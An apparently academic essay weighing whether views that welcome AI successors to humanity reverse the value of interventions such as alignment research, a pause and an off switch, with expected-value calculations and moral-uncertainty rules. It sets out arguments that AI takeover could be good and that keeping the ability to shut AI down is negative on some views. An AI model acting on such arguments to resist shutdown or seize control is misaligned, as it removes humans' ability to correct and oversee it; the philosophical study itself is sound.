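Barnett thinks that the objection relies on an unjustified belief that biological matter is special. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that octopuses are widely thought to be conscious although their nervous systems have almost nothing in common with ours. If so, consciousness evolved more than once, which suggests that sophisticated minds tend to develop it. He adds that the leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and that a computer could process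 information the same way.

Octopuses are weaker evidence than he suggests. Like humans, they evolved by natural selection and have bodies to keep alive. The example shows that consciousness doesn't need a human type of brain, but it may still need something else that living creatures share and computers lack.

Experts disagree about which digital systems could have experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, recorded participants' reasons for their answers. Some expect digital minds soon because they think the right kind of information processing is enough to produce them. Another answer was that pleasant and unpleasant experiences are unlikely in artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, but very likely in a detailed copy of a human brain. If this second view is correct, Shiller's successors are possible, but the AI systems most likely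 to take over would not be among them.

Shiller thinks it is reasonable to doubt whether anyone could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. He warns people who dislike his conclusion not to rely on this doubt, since a better science of consciousness might remove it and leave them with no moral objection. No such science exists yet. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical". Its criteria for counting a system as one are traits that make the system's interests appear to matter morally, because these are easier to check than whether its interests do matter.

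Preference utilitarians could avoid the problem, because they think what matters is that beings get what they want, and an AI might want things without feeling anything. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a proposal for artificial successors, grants that knowledge or achievement might be good for an unconscious being, but doubts that they would be worth much. It asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sort of sleepwalker, writing superb books or playing superb chess without being aware of it. Few would, and it is hard to see why a civilisation of sleepwalkers should be more attractive.

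In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett considers someone who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70% confident that AI systems would be. This person might conclude that a human future is better in expectation. Barnett replies that AI systems might also be more conscious than humans, or produce more value from the same energy and matter. If the AI future has a 30% chance of being worthless, it must otherwise be about 1.43 times as good as the human future to match it in expectation. It could easily meet this threshold if AI systems can have much better experiences than people. But humans who kept control could also build such systems, so the possibility of better minds does not by itself favour an AI takeover.

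### Whether they would create anything of value

Conscious AI systems might still build a poor future. They might have dull or miserable lives, or spend most of their resources on projects that do nobody any good. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* argues that there is little reason to expect an AI that escapes human control to have the qualities anyone would want in a successor, because people would have built it as a tool for some task, with no thought of giving it a life worth living. In the commentary's example, an AI told to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible infects everyone with cancer to speed up its research.

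Barnett expects real AI systems to be less alien than this. They learn from human writing, so they will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable even if they don't end up with human preferences. He also doubts that humans set a high standard. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Many people also want to leave wild places alone, even where a utilitarian would rather build data centres full of happy minds. An AI civilisation might do better by utilitarian standards even if nobody planned it.

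An alignment researcher answered him with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI that served all human values equally would give yours a weight of one in a thousand. An AI with values drawn at random from the full million would give yours an average weight of one in a million, so you would do a thousand times better under the first AI.

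The result depends on treating your values as one item in a very long list. Barnett objects that wanting to create good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious being might reach independently. If so, drawing the values again might produce more utilitarians than before. The researcher replied in the same discussion that simplicity alone doesn't explain why some humans are utilitarians. Humans' pleasure, pain and empathy also seem important, and an AI may have none of these. Barnett thinks an AI would probably have feelings and would at least be able to model what others feel. But a torturer can also model what others feel, so this ability is little evidence that an AI would want others to be happy.

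Another of Barnett's critics argued that nearly all the value in a utilitarian's best future would come from someone deliberately trying to create it. A civilisation that used even a modest share of its resources to make the best possible lives could produce far more happiness than one in which happiness was a by-product of economic activity. If this is correct, a future under human control could be very valuable even though most humans are not utilitarians, as long as some people cared about creating such lives and had the means to do it. There are such people now, whereas nobody knows whether an AI that seized power would care about this at all.

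This seems to me the best utilitarian reason to prefer human control, though it is far from decisive.

 Humans might never use their resources this way, and a group that held all the power might have cruel values.

### Equal ignorance and equal value

Barnett's fallback position is that nobody knows which future would be better. An AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than a human one, so he thinks people should suspend judgement rather than assume the human future is better.

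Someone can be unsure which of two futures would be better without expecting them to be equally good. Suppose a human future is worth 1, while an AI future has an even chance of being worth 1 or nothing. Someone who believed this couldn't be certain that the human future would be better, but should still value the AI future at only 0.5. A 10% chance that the AI future was worth 10 would be enough to make up the difference. Which future has the higher expected value therefore depends on how likely someone thinks each possibility is and how much they think it would be worth.

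Even a small difference in value between an AI future and a human future would matter a great deal. David Denkenberger, commenting on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argued that the two are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same value. On Bostrom's figure of 10²³ lives, a difference of 1% is worth 10²¹ lives, over a hundred billion times the number of people alive today. Unless something cancels out the difference, Barnett was wrong to call the replacement of humanity a local and short-term disaster.

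Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually anyway, so preventing a takeover now would extend human control only by a period that is very short on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger replied that this argument holds only if the eventual loss of control is certain. With even a one-in-a-billion chance that humans keep control for good, a 1% difference in value would still be worth a trillion lives in expectation.

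Denkenberger has the better argument about the size of the stakes, but his calculation doesn't show which future is better. If the AI future were 1% better, the same calculation would favour a takeover just as strongly. Someone who thinks this much is at stake but doesn't know which future is better has a reason to keep the choice open, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued.

### What the last generation would lose

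Shiller's principle requires people to make sacrifices only when they would lose comparatively little, so his argument fails if replacement would be miserable for the last humans. Torres suggests that it might be. In an ordinary disaster, people can comfort each other with the thought that the world will go on. If they knew humanity was ending, they might feel a despair that no other disaster would cause.

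The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine knowing that we will each live a long and normal life, but that thirty days after our own death a catastrophe will kill everyone else. He thinks this knowledge would take away much of the point of what we do. There would be little reason to spend decades looking for a cure for cancer if nobody would be left to need it.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial descendants could fill the gap. They would need to be enough like humans to care about similar things. They could then use the cure or enjoy the art that people left behind, or at least carry on similar projects, since a robot would have little use for a cure for cancer. They might also be more reliable successors than biological children, because disease would be less likely to wipe them out. Danaher offers this as a reason for people who want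 their lives to have meaning, and does not claim that they have an overriding duty to create such beings.

This is a good answer to Scheffler's worry, but it works only for successors who share many human concerns. It also leaves out people who want human grandchildren, not just someone to appreciate their work. Shiller's proposal could allow those people to have children, but if many of them do, humanity will not die out.

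### Whether humanity has a value of its own

Torres divides views about human extinction into three families, based on a distinction between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. On an equivalence view, nothing else could make extinction bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered, nothing bad would have happened. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because of what would be missing, such as future happiness, art or science. On a pro-extinction view, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, often because life contains so much suffering. Most people with this view still oppose killing anyone.

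The division shows that people who welcome AI successors need not be pro-extinction in Torres's sense. Shiller wants the world to be full of creatures with better lives, and does not think an empty world would be better than a human one. The table applies the three families to a violent takeover and to Shiller's proposal. Further-loss views have two rows because they differ on what would be missing.

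| View | Conscious AI systems kill everyone and build a flourishing civilisation | Humans gradually and freely give way to happier successors |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss: wellbeing is what matters | The deaths are bad, but the new civilisation may make up for them | Good, if total wellbeing is higher |
| Further-loss: humanity itself matters | Very bad, because of the deaths and the loss of humanity | Bad, even if everyone agrees to it |
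| Pro-extinction, because of suffering | The killing is very bad, and the result is better only if the AI systems suffer less than humans would have | Better only if the successors suffer less |

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres never explains why these should be the three main positions, and that Torres describes whole schools of thought on the basis of a few texts. Vilaça also objects that Torres applied the label "digital eugenics" to an article Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. That article proposed artificial successors as a way to save something of human value if extinction were unavoidable, and did not recommend replacing anyone. Vilaça has a personal stake, but the complaint about the label is fair. The criticism of the three families is less serious. They may not cover every view, but the distinction between the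 process and the state is clear and useful even if Torres relied on few texts, and Vilaça allows that the overview may help to introduce the debate.

People in the third row can reject Shiller's conclusion even if all his factual assumptions are true. He asks them what would be lost. If struggle and imperfection make life better, he argues, designers could give the successors the right amount of both, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. If diversity is valuable, artificial creatures could be far more varied than people are. If the survival of the species matters, a small community of humans would be enough. He grants that no artificial creature could be natural in the way that humans are, but thinks it is arbitrary to treat naturalness as so important.

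These replies rest on the assumption that humanity is valuable because of some quality that other beings could also have, but people don't always value things for such qualities. A parent would refuse to exchange their child for a happier and more talented one, and could reasonably do so without naming a quality that the replacement lacked. Whether such attachments can justify preferring a whole species is a question about partiality, but a total utilitarian cannot appeal to them either way.

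### What a total utilitarian can reject

A total utilitarian could oppose replacement while still thinking that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing. They could doubt the premise about artificial minds, which is a claim about what is possible, or the premise that successors would be free of human vices, which is a prediction about engineering. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists, among its optimistic answers, the opinion that digital minds' welfare would be slightly positive in expectation, which falls far short of the excellent lives that Shiller has in mind.

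The premise about resources is also open to doubt. Shiller mentions only the resources of this planet, where humans and artificial creatures might compete for land and energy. If a civilisation could support 10²³ lives across space, keeping ten billion humans on Earth would use a tiny part of its resources. Utilitarians would then have a strong case for creating happy artificial minds, but only a very weak one for getting rid of humans to make room for them. Humans might also improve themselves. Shiller predicts that this would be harder than starting again and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space, but a total utilitarian could dispute both predictions.

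A total utilitarian can't reject the moral premise, because total utilitarianism requires more than the Future Beneficence Principle does. It requires people to benefit future generations even at great sacrifice to themselves, as long as the benefit is greater than the sacrifice. A total utilitarian also can't say that an artificial mind's happiness counts for less than a human's, or that the human species matters apart from the wellbeing it contains. *Eigenism* (2026) accepts that utilitarian reasoning favours replacement if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy. It avoids the conclusion by giving up impartial evaluation, and therefore utilitarianism.

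Total utilitarianism would not always support Shiller's ban on force either. A total utilitarian would oppose a violent takeover if it reduced total wellbeing, for instance because the AI systems that carried it out went on to mistreat other minds. But if the takeover greatly increased total wellbeing, a total utilitarian would have to accept it, even though the deaths of eight billion people would count heavily against it. A robustness test that includes total utilitarianism therefore already includes a view that would welcome humanity's replacement in some circumstances.

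## Which interventions change sign when the view is counted

Many interventions against human extinction can still pass a robustness test that counts views welcoming humanity's replacement. People with these views want something to come after humanity, and many causes of extinction would leave nothing behind. Most of them also care what the successor is like or how it comes to power.

The table gives the sign of six interventions under each of the four kinds of view. The first four aim to prevent extinction or a takeover, while the last two mainly affect how good a future with AI would be. A long pause means a delay of ten or twenty years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is proposing a delay of about that length, which would put off superintelligence until 2040.

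Few people with pro-successor views have discussed these interventions one by one, so most entries in the table are inferences from what they have said about related questions, and are marked as such. Each entry gives the sign that follows from the view, which may differ from what a particular holder of the view thinks about the intervention.

| Intervention | Any-successor | Worthy-successor | Voluntary-replacement | Handover |
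|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing engineered pandemics | Positive (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive (inferred) |
| Alignment research | Negative | Depends on what humans would do with control (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive |
| A long pause | Negative | Positive if people use the time well (inferred); negative if it never ends | Probably positive (inferred) | Positive if people use the time well, negative if it never ends (inferred) |
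| Keeping the ability to shut AI down | Negative | Positive until a worthy AI exists, then negative (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive before the handover, negative after it (inferred) |
| Research on AI consciousness | About neutral (inferred) | Positive | Positive (inferred) | Positive (inferred) |
| Preventing a permanent human dictatorship | Positive | Positive (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive (inferred) |

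### Extinction that leaves no successor

Tremlett pointed out that an engineered pandemic that killed everybody while AI systems still depended on people would leave no successor. On the any-successor view, this would be a disaster because the more capable beings would never arrive. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton described a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. A pandemic would stop that last step, which is the one Sutton is proud of. Faggella's image of humanity as a torch has the same implication, since a torch that goes out too early cannot pass on its flame.

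On the voluntary-replacement view, a deadly pandemic is bad because it kills people who have not agreed to die, and because it leaves nobody to build the happier creatures that Shiller wants or the artificial offspring that Danaher hopes for. On the handover view, it is bad because there would be no AI able to take over.

Someone who hopes that AI will replace humanity in 2100 has a strong reason to prevent a pandemic in 2030, a nuclear war, or any other disaster that would end both humanity and its machines.

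The any-successor entry could change once AI systems can run power stations and make their own chips. A pandemic that killed every human would then leave a successor, and might remove the main obstacle to succession. On the worthy-successor view, the sign would depend on whether the surviving AI systems had the right qualities. The sign would stay positive on the voluntary-replacement view, because the pandemic would still kill people against their will.

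It is already unclear on Gloor's suffering-focused view whether preventing pandemics is good or bad overall, so pandemic prevention is not robustly good on every moral view, even if the test leaves out pro-successor views.

### Interventions that keep humans in control

Alignment research, a pause and an off switch all make it less likely that AI will soon replace humanity. On the any-successor view, this counts against all three, whatever the AI is like.

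Much of the evidence for these entries comes from Sutton. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to define them. He also said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He suggested that some systems might be more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for things like self-driving cars. At a conference two years later, he criticised calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he saw all three as attempts at centralised control driven by fear.

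But Sutton's view only partly matches the any-successor column. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Patel suggested that developers could teach AI systems to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, much as parents teach their children, without first agreeing on the true morality. Sutton doubted that universal values exist, but he did not object to teaching general principles. He might therefore welcome some alignment research while opposing strict control over AI systems' goals. The three negative signs come from the unconditional version of the view, which is closer to e/acc's position than to Sutton's.

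Even on the any-successor view, the sign of alignment research is less certain than it looks. AI systems that ignore instructions are hard to sell, so research that makes them follow instructions also makes them more profitable and attracts investment. If alignment research speeds up AI development by more than it reduces the chance of a takeover, someone with this view should welcome it.

People with the worthy-successor view often say they oppose alignment. According to Vox, successionists at Faggella's symposium argued that it is wrong to align AI with human values, because AI systems could become our moral superiors. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella told a reporter that his earlier event in San Francisco was not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". He objects to AI that serves people forever, but alignment research need not lead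 to that. A designer might intend to build a wise and independent being that loves philosophy. Without some way to give an AI a chosen character, people could get a worthy successor only by luck.

A pause raises a similar question about how long is too long. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a tweet in which Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. That view rules out a permanent pause but not a pause until 2040, and someone with high standards for AI successors could use the years to work out how to recognise one that meets them.

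The handover view also leaves room for a temporary pause, because AI systems would need time to build up the track record that Bentham's Bulldog requires. A person can argue for a long delay and still picture a handover at the end of it. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five others wrote the proposal to wait until 2040, and his scenario *AI 2040* ends in a willing handover.

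On the voluntary-replacement view, a pause would give people time to decide whether they want to be replaced. The main drawback, which Barnett stresses, is that some people would die natural deaths that AI might have prevented. Those deaths wouldn't violate a rule against killing or coercion, but most people who hold the view presumably care about saving lives too, so the table lists a pause as only "probably positive".

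On the worthy-successor view, the off switch is useful while nobody knows which AI systems are worthy, because it protects the world from getting stuck with a bad successor. But once a worthy AI existed, frightened humans could use the switch to destroy it. On the handover view, humans who could turn off the AI would still have the final say, so they would eventually have to give up the switch to complete the handover.

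If replacement is to be voluntary, people need some way to refuse it, so the off switch has a positive sign on that view. But if AI systems are persons, shutting one down against its will might count as killing someone. A switch that suspended the AI without erasing it would avoid some of this problem. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, would bring even unaligned AI systems into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with children whose values differ from their own. If AI systems had such rights, their owners could not turn them off whenever they liked.

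### Consciousness and dictatorship

Faggella's podcast interview with the astrophysicist Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Anyone who accepts that advice needs to know whether AI systems are conscious before deciding whether to follow it. Faggella needs to know too, since only a conscious AI could carry his flame. On the worthy-successor view, consciousness research is therefore one of the most useful things people could do.

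It is also useful to anyone deciding whether to have artificial descendants, as people would under Shiller's proposal. On the handover view, whoever governs needs to know which minds can suffer, even though an AI that felt nothing might still govern well. Only the any-successor view gives no clear reason to care about the answer, since it requires only that a successor have superior capability.

Consciousness research would leave open whether a conscious AI should be given control. Christiano distinguishes an AI whose own life matters from an AI that would make the universe better if it got its way. An AI could be conscious and still rule cruelly or pointlessly. Christiano worries that people who rightly want to treat AI systems with compassion will conclude that they should be happy with whatever those systems choose to do. The title of the Rees episode, taken literally, implies the same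 conclusion. Consciousness research could therefore do harm on the worthy-successor view if people treated a positive finding as enough reason to hand over the world.

A permanent human dictatorship would be bad on all four views. The dictator would probably keep AI as a tool for controlling people, and would choose any AI successor. Replacement could not be voluntary if most people had no say. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that both should avoid centralised control based on fear. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he has called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and warned that centralised control would obstruct it.

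Some people see the danger of dictatorship as a reason to keep AI succession possible. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong series critical of successionism, asked what would happen if humans generally tend towards totalitarianism and an unlucky path of technological development leaves them stuck there. The commenter wanted a long period of reflection about what should come next. A dictatorship could prevent that reflection, so even someone who shares this pessimism about human politics has reason to work against dictatorship.

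Pausing AI could make a dictatorship harder to prevent. To enforce a pause, governments would have to monitor who has large amounts of computing power, and they could abuse this new authority. Sutton told his audience in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". His warning is reasonable, but it applies to some proposals more than others. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project wants to spread power across more companies and countries and make AI companies more transparent. A pause that achieved this could make a dictatorship less likely.

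### Christiano's argument for keeping the choice open

The hardest entry in the table is the sign of alignment research under the worthy-successor view. Christiano argues that it is positive, and his argument does not depend on any special attachment to humans. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes and disputes the post in which he makes it.

Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want. He thinks some unaligned AIs would still be good successors, by which he means that he would rather humanity gave them control of the world than took a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI.

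Christiano's main example is a thought experiment he admits is impractical. People simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces an intelligent civilisation, which they then let out into the real world. The members of this civilisation would not share all our goals, but they would have come about much as we did. Christiano finds it hard to see why small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than ours, should make their future much less valuable. He also appeals to the golden rule, because if we were the ones in the simulation, we would want the people outside to be generous.

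Christiano is less confident about the AI systems that companies are likely to build. People who welcome AI successors often compare them to children. He replies that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. An AI designed to seem lovable might still be this sort of successor. If people sympathised with every system that could elicit sympathy, they would lose the ability to choose successors that deserved it.

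When he forced himself to guess, Christiano estimated that the flourishing of unaligned AI might recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He added that further thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%. The expected value of alignment research would turn negative only if the figure exceeded 100%, making unaligned AI the better outcome.

Christiano prefers an aligned AI for its option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If people build an aligned AI, they can spend centuries thinking about what makes life worthwhile and then create a successor if that seems best. If they give control to an unaligned AI and later discover that this was a mistake, they probably can't take control back. His backup plan, if alignment proves too difficult, would be to deliberately create a good but unaligned successor.

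This argument should interest Faggella more than an appeal to human dignity would. In it, human control is a way to get a better successor, and humans might eventually choose to give up that control.

### When the option is worth more than the takeover

A calculation on the worthy-successor view's own scale shows when the argument works. Let the best successor be worth 1, and let a world with no valuable beings in it be worth 0. The calculation needs three other quantities:

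- *b* is the value of a human future without succession.
- *s* is the chance that humans who keep control later choose a worthy successor, which for simplicity is the best one.
- *u* is the expected value of an uncontrolled takeover.

If humans keep control, there is a chance *s* of getting a future worth 1 and a chance 1 − *s* of getting one worth *b*. The expected value of human control is therefore *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*. Alignment research that makes a takeover less likely has a positive sign when

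*s* + (1 − *s*)*b* > *u*.

How much the research lowers the chance of a takeover affects the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. If it moves one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control, the gain is one hundredth of the difference in value between the two outcomes.

Suppose that *s* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1. Human control is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so alignment research is good unless a takeover has an expected value above 0.46. If *s* is only 0.05, human control is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and a takeover would be preferable if its expected value were above 0.145. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *s*, *b* or the expected value of a takeover.

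To estimate *u*, someone with the worthy-successor view would have to ask how often an AI that escaped human control would be worthy. Suppose the chance is one in five and every other takeover is worth nothing, so that *u* is 0.2. With *b* still at 0.1, alignment research changes sign when *s* is about 0.11, so its sign is positive when *s* is 0.4 and negative when *s* is 0.05. A person who expected one takeover in five to produce a worthy successor should therefore still support alignment research if humans had more than a one in nine chance of choosing a worthy successor later.

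*u* could be negative if an AI that took over caused suffering on the scale that Gloor fears. The AI might also spread through space and displace alien civilisations that would have been more valuable, which could make a takeover worse than an extinction that left no successor. *b* could also be negative. The same commenter on *Alignment and succession* asked what would follow if humans stayed in control and made AI systems suffer on a huge scale. With *b* at −0.5 and *s* at 0.4, human control would be worth 0.1.

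The formula also explains the negative sign on the any-successor view. If every capable AI counts as the best possible successor, a successful takeover is worth 1. Human control is worth less than 1 unless humans are certain to hand over or would do just as well themselves. Waiting has no option value, because all the successors are equally good. The only exception is a takeover that might fail after killing everyone, for instance because the AI could not maintain its own machines. If that risk lowered *u* to 0.9, alignment research would have a positive sign only when *s* was above about 0.89.

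On the handover view, *b* may be tiny, and Bentham's Bulldog guesses that it is at most 0.01. At 0.01, almost the whole case for keeping control depends on the chance of a later handover, and someone who thought that chance was small could prefer a rather poor takeover to continued control. Holders of the view therefore have a reason to work on AI systems that people could trust, since an uncontrolled takeover would happen without any of the tests that Bentham's Bulldog requires.

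### If humans never hand over

Humans who had aligned AI would be rich, healthy and powerful, and might see no reason to give up their place to anyone. They might also grow used to AI servants and find AI rulers absurd. Someone who takes this possibility seriously should give *s* a low value. This makes Christiano's argument much weaker, because an option is worth little to someone who expects nobody to use it.

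Sutton's own forecast supports the opposite conclusion. He told Patel that succession is inevitable because the world has no unified government to stop it, researchers will discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. If he is right, delaying succession only gives people more time to influence which successor comes, and the fear of a permanent human empire is misplaced. But the forecast does not make *s* high, because an inevitable successor may not be worthy.

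People might also hand over to the wrong AI. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they choose a worthy successor, a 20% chance that a charming but worthless AI fools them, and a 40% chance that they keep control permanently. With *b* at 0.1, human control is then worth 0.44, compared with 0.46 without the risk of being fooled. The difference is small because a human future is worth little on this scale. It would be larger for someone who valued human futures more or expected the mistake to be more common.

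Succession can also be partial. On most versions of the worthy-successor view, the division of space that Bentham's Bulldog suggests would achieve nearly all the value of a complete replacement. It is surely easier to persuade people to give up galaxies they will never visit than to give up their homes, so a partial handover may be a good deal more likely than humanity agreeing to disappear.

### The costs of waiting

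Apart from the deaths that Barnett counts against delay, the direct loss from waiting is tiny. If a successor civilisation would last a billion years, delaying it by a century would lose one ten-millionth of that time.

The greater danger is that some other disaster will happen first. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of an extinction that leaves no successor, the chance over a century is almost 10%. That would reduce the value of human control in the first example from 0.46 to about 0.42. This risk matters more for a long pause than for alignment research, which may not delay AI at all. It also gives people who want to wait for a better successor a reason to work on preventing pandemics, because waiting is less risky in a safer world.

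### Whether alignment would entrench human values

The most serious reply is that alignment might remove the option it is supposed to preserve. A government or company with an aligned superintelligence could use it to make its own values permanent. If the AI did exactly what its owners wanted and they never wanted to reconsider, *s* would be zero. Human control would then be worth only *b*, or 0.1 in the examples, and a takeover with an expected value of 0.2 would be better.

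Suppose there is an even chance that whoever controls the first aligned AI locks in their values, making *s* 0, and that otherwise *s* is 0.4 as before. Overall, *s* is then 0.2, and human control is worth 0.28. That is still more than a takeover worth 0.2, so alignment research still has positive value, but much less than before. On the worthy-successor view, alignment research and preventing dictatorship therefore support each other. Solving alignment in a world heading for dictatorship might make the worst human future permanent.

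Barnett makes a more basic objection in his *Shortform*, where he calls privileging human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective. He would say that letting humans choose the successor gives their preferences an unearned priority. This is a fair criticism of people who assume that human choices are good because humans make them, but Christiano's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. He thinks humans might choose well, and gives them credit on the worthy-successor scale only to the extent that they do. If a random takeover were more likely to produce something valuable, his calculation would favour the takeover.

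Christiano has to assume that a careful choice is usually better than an accident. That seems right for a civilisation that has time to reflect and involves many people in the decision, but it is much less obvious for a small group that has just won a race to build superintelligence.

### What survives of the original claim

Counting the any-successor view turns alignment research, a long pause and the off switch negative. These interventions are central to AI safety, so this one view is enough to make much of the field fail a test that requires a positive sign on every view counted. The result does not depend on the numbers in the calculation, because no realistic chance of a later handover would satisfy someone who thinks any capable AI is an acceptable successor.

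The claim is wrong about extinction in general, because people with pro-successor views have as much reason as anyone to prevent a pandemic or nuclear war that would destroy both humans and AI systems. It is also wrong about most pro-successor views. Alignment research is good on the voluntary-replacement and handover views, and it is good on the worthy-successor view if choosing a successor later is likely enough to turn out better than an accidental takeover. A permanent ban on advanced AI is less robust than alignment research because it is also bad on the worthy-successor and handover views.

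## A veto, a vote or a weight

The any-successor view makes alignment research fail the robustness test only if the test requires every view to agree, which gives each admitted view a veto. Other rules give a view a vote, which counts for more the higher our credence in the view, or a weight, which also depends on how much would be at stake if the view were true. A view with a credence of 1% can block an intervention if it has a veto, but hardly counts if it has a vote. If it has a weight, it can be decisive when the stakes are high enough.

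*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a small example in which three reasonable rules lead to three different meals for someone whose moral beliefs stay the same. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts both, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. If she follows her most credible view, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. If she considers how serious each possible wrong would be, the curry is probably best.

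### Why a veto needs an admission rule

Agreement among all the views is an excellent reason to go ahead with an intervention. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a principle called Dominance, on which a person should prefer one option to another if it is better on some of the views she takes seriously and equally good on the rest. Dominance does not rank the options when the views conflict, but the strict robustness test still fails any intervention that a single view opposes.

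Nothing can pass such a test if it consults every possible moral view. For example, someone could hold that humans must never interfere with mosquitoes, no matter how many children that would save. This view is absurd but possible, so distributing bed nets against malaria fails the test. Some possible view will likewise reject any other intervention, and doing nothing fails too, because someone could hold that inaction is wrong. The test therefore can't even serve as advice to be cautious, though in practice a funder who waits for something to pass will end up doing nothing.

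Consulting only the views in which a person has some credence doesn't help much. MacAskill and his co-authors think that for any option, a real decision-maker will have at least a little credence in a theory on which that option is infinitely wrong. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could change her mind, even if everyone whose judgement she respected came to accept the theory after long reflection.

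MacAskill and colleagues also describe a woman who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and gives her remaining 0.01% credence to a view on which different people's wellbeing can't be compared. She can save a hundred lives or spare a different person a headache. The second view leaves open how much each benefit is worth, so if she requires agreement under every way of assigning those values, she can't conclude that saving the hundred lives matters more. They avoid this result by putting the two views on a common scale, where her much greater credence in utilitarianism favors saving the hundred lives.

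A unanimity test is useful only if it excludes most views. Once a view is included, its credence no longer matters, so an any-successor view blocks alignment research whether it has 1% credence or 40%. Someone who wants alignment research to pass must therefore argue that the view should not count at all. Under the other rules, they could admit that the view might be true and argue that it is unlikely.

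### A threshold of credence

A looser test would pass an intervention if the views that favour it have a combined credence of at least 90%. Alignment research would pass if the views against it had no more than 10%. This also solves the problem of how to count views, because splitting total utilitarianism into two versions adds a view without adding credence.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training software agents to act when they are unsure which moral theory is right, uses the name Proportional Say for the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns to its options.

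However, a threshold treats trivial and grave objections alike. Suppose someone has 51% credence that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm, and 49% credence that it is much worse. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This is slightly better than doing nothing on the first view but gravely wrong on the second. MacAskill and his co-authors point out that going by the bare majority therefore seems reckless. A 90% threshold would rule out the harmful act, but it would also rule out a project that saved thousands of lives if she had 11% credence in a view on which the project was a minor waste of money.

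Thresholds can also produce circular rankings. Newberry and Ord imagine three equally credible theories. One ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. A then ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, each with two thirds of the credence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that requiring a larger majority makes such circles rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Even a 90% threshold allows a circle with ten options and ten equally credible views. A funder who only compares each project with doing nothing avoids this problem, but one who uses the threshold to rank projects against each other might not.

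### The most credible view, or a parliament

A person could also follow the moral view that she finds most credible and ignore the rest. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of this rule, called My Favourite Theory, in 2014. In their version, a less credible view matters only when the more credible ones permit every option. The rule doesn't require comparing stakes, and many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians seem to live by something like it. Under this rule, most people would give pro-successor views no influence on alignment research.

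The problem is that the answer depends on how one divides up moral views. Suppose someone has 20% credence in the any-successor view and spreads the other 80% equally over eight ordinary views that all favour alignment research. The any-successor view is then her favourite, because each of the others has only 10%. Under the rule, she should oppose alignment research even though she is 80% confident that it is good. If she instead treats the eight views as versions of a single theory, she should support it.

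Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories are the same only if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that this divides moral views much too finely. Someone might be 98% confident that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but unsure how much more. Her confidence could end up split among 98 slightly different theories at 1% each. If she gave utilitarianism the remaining 2%, she would have to follow it, because it would be her most probable theory.

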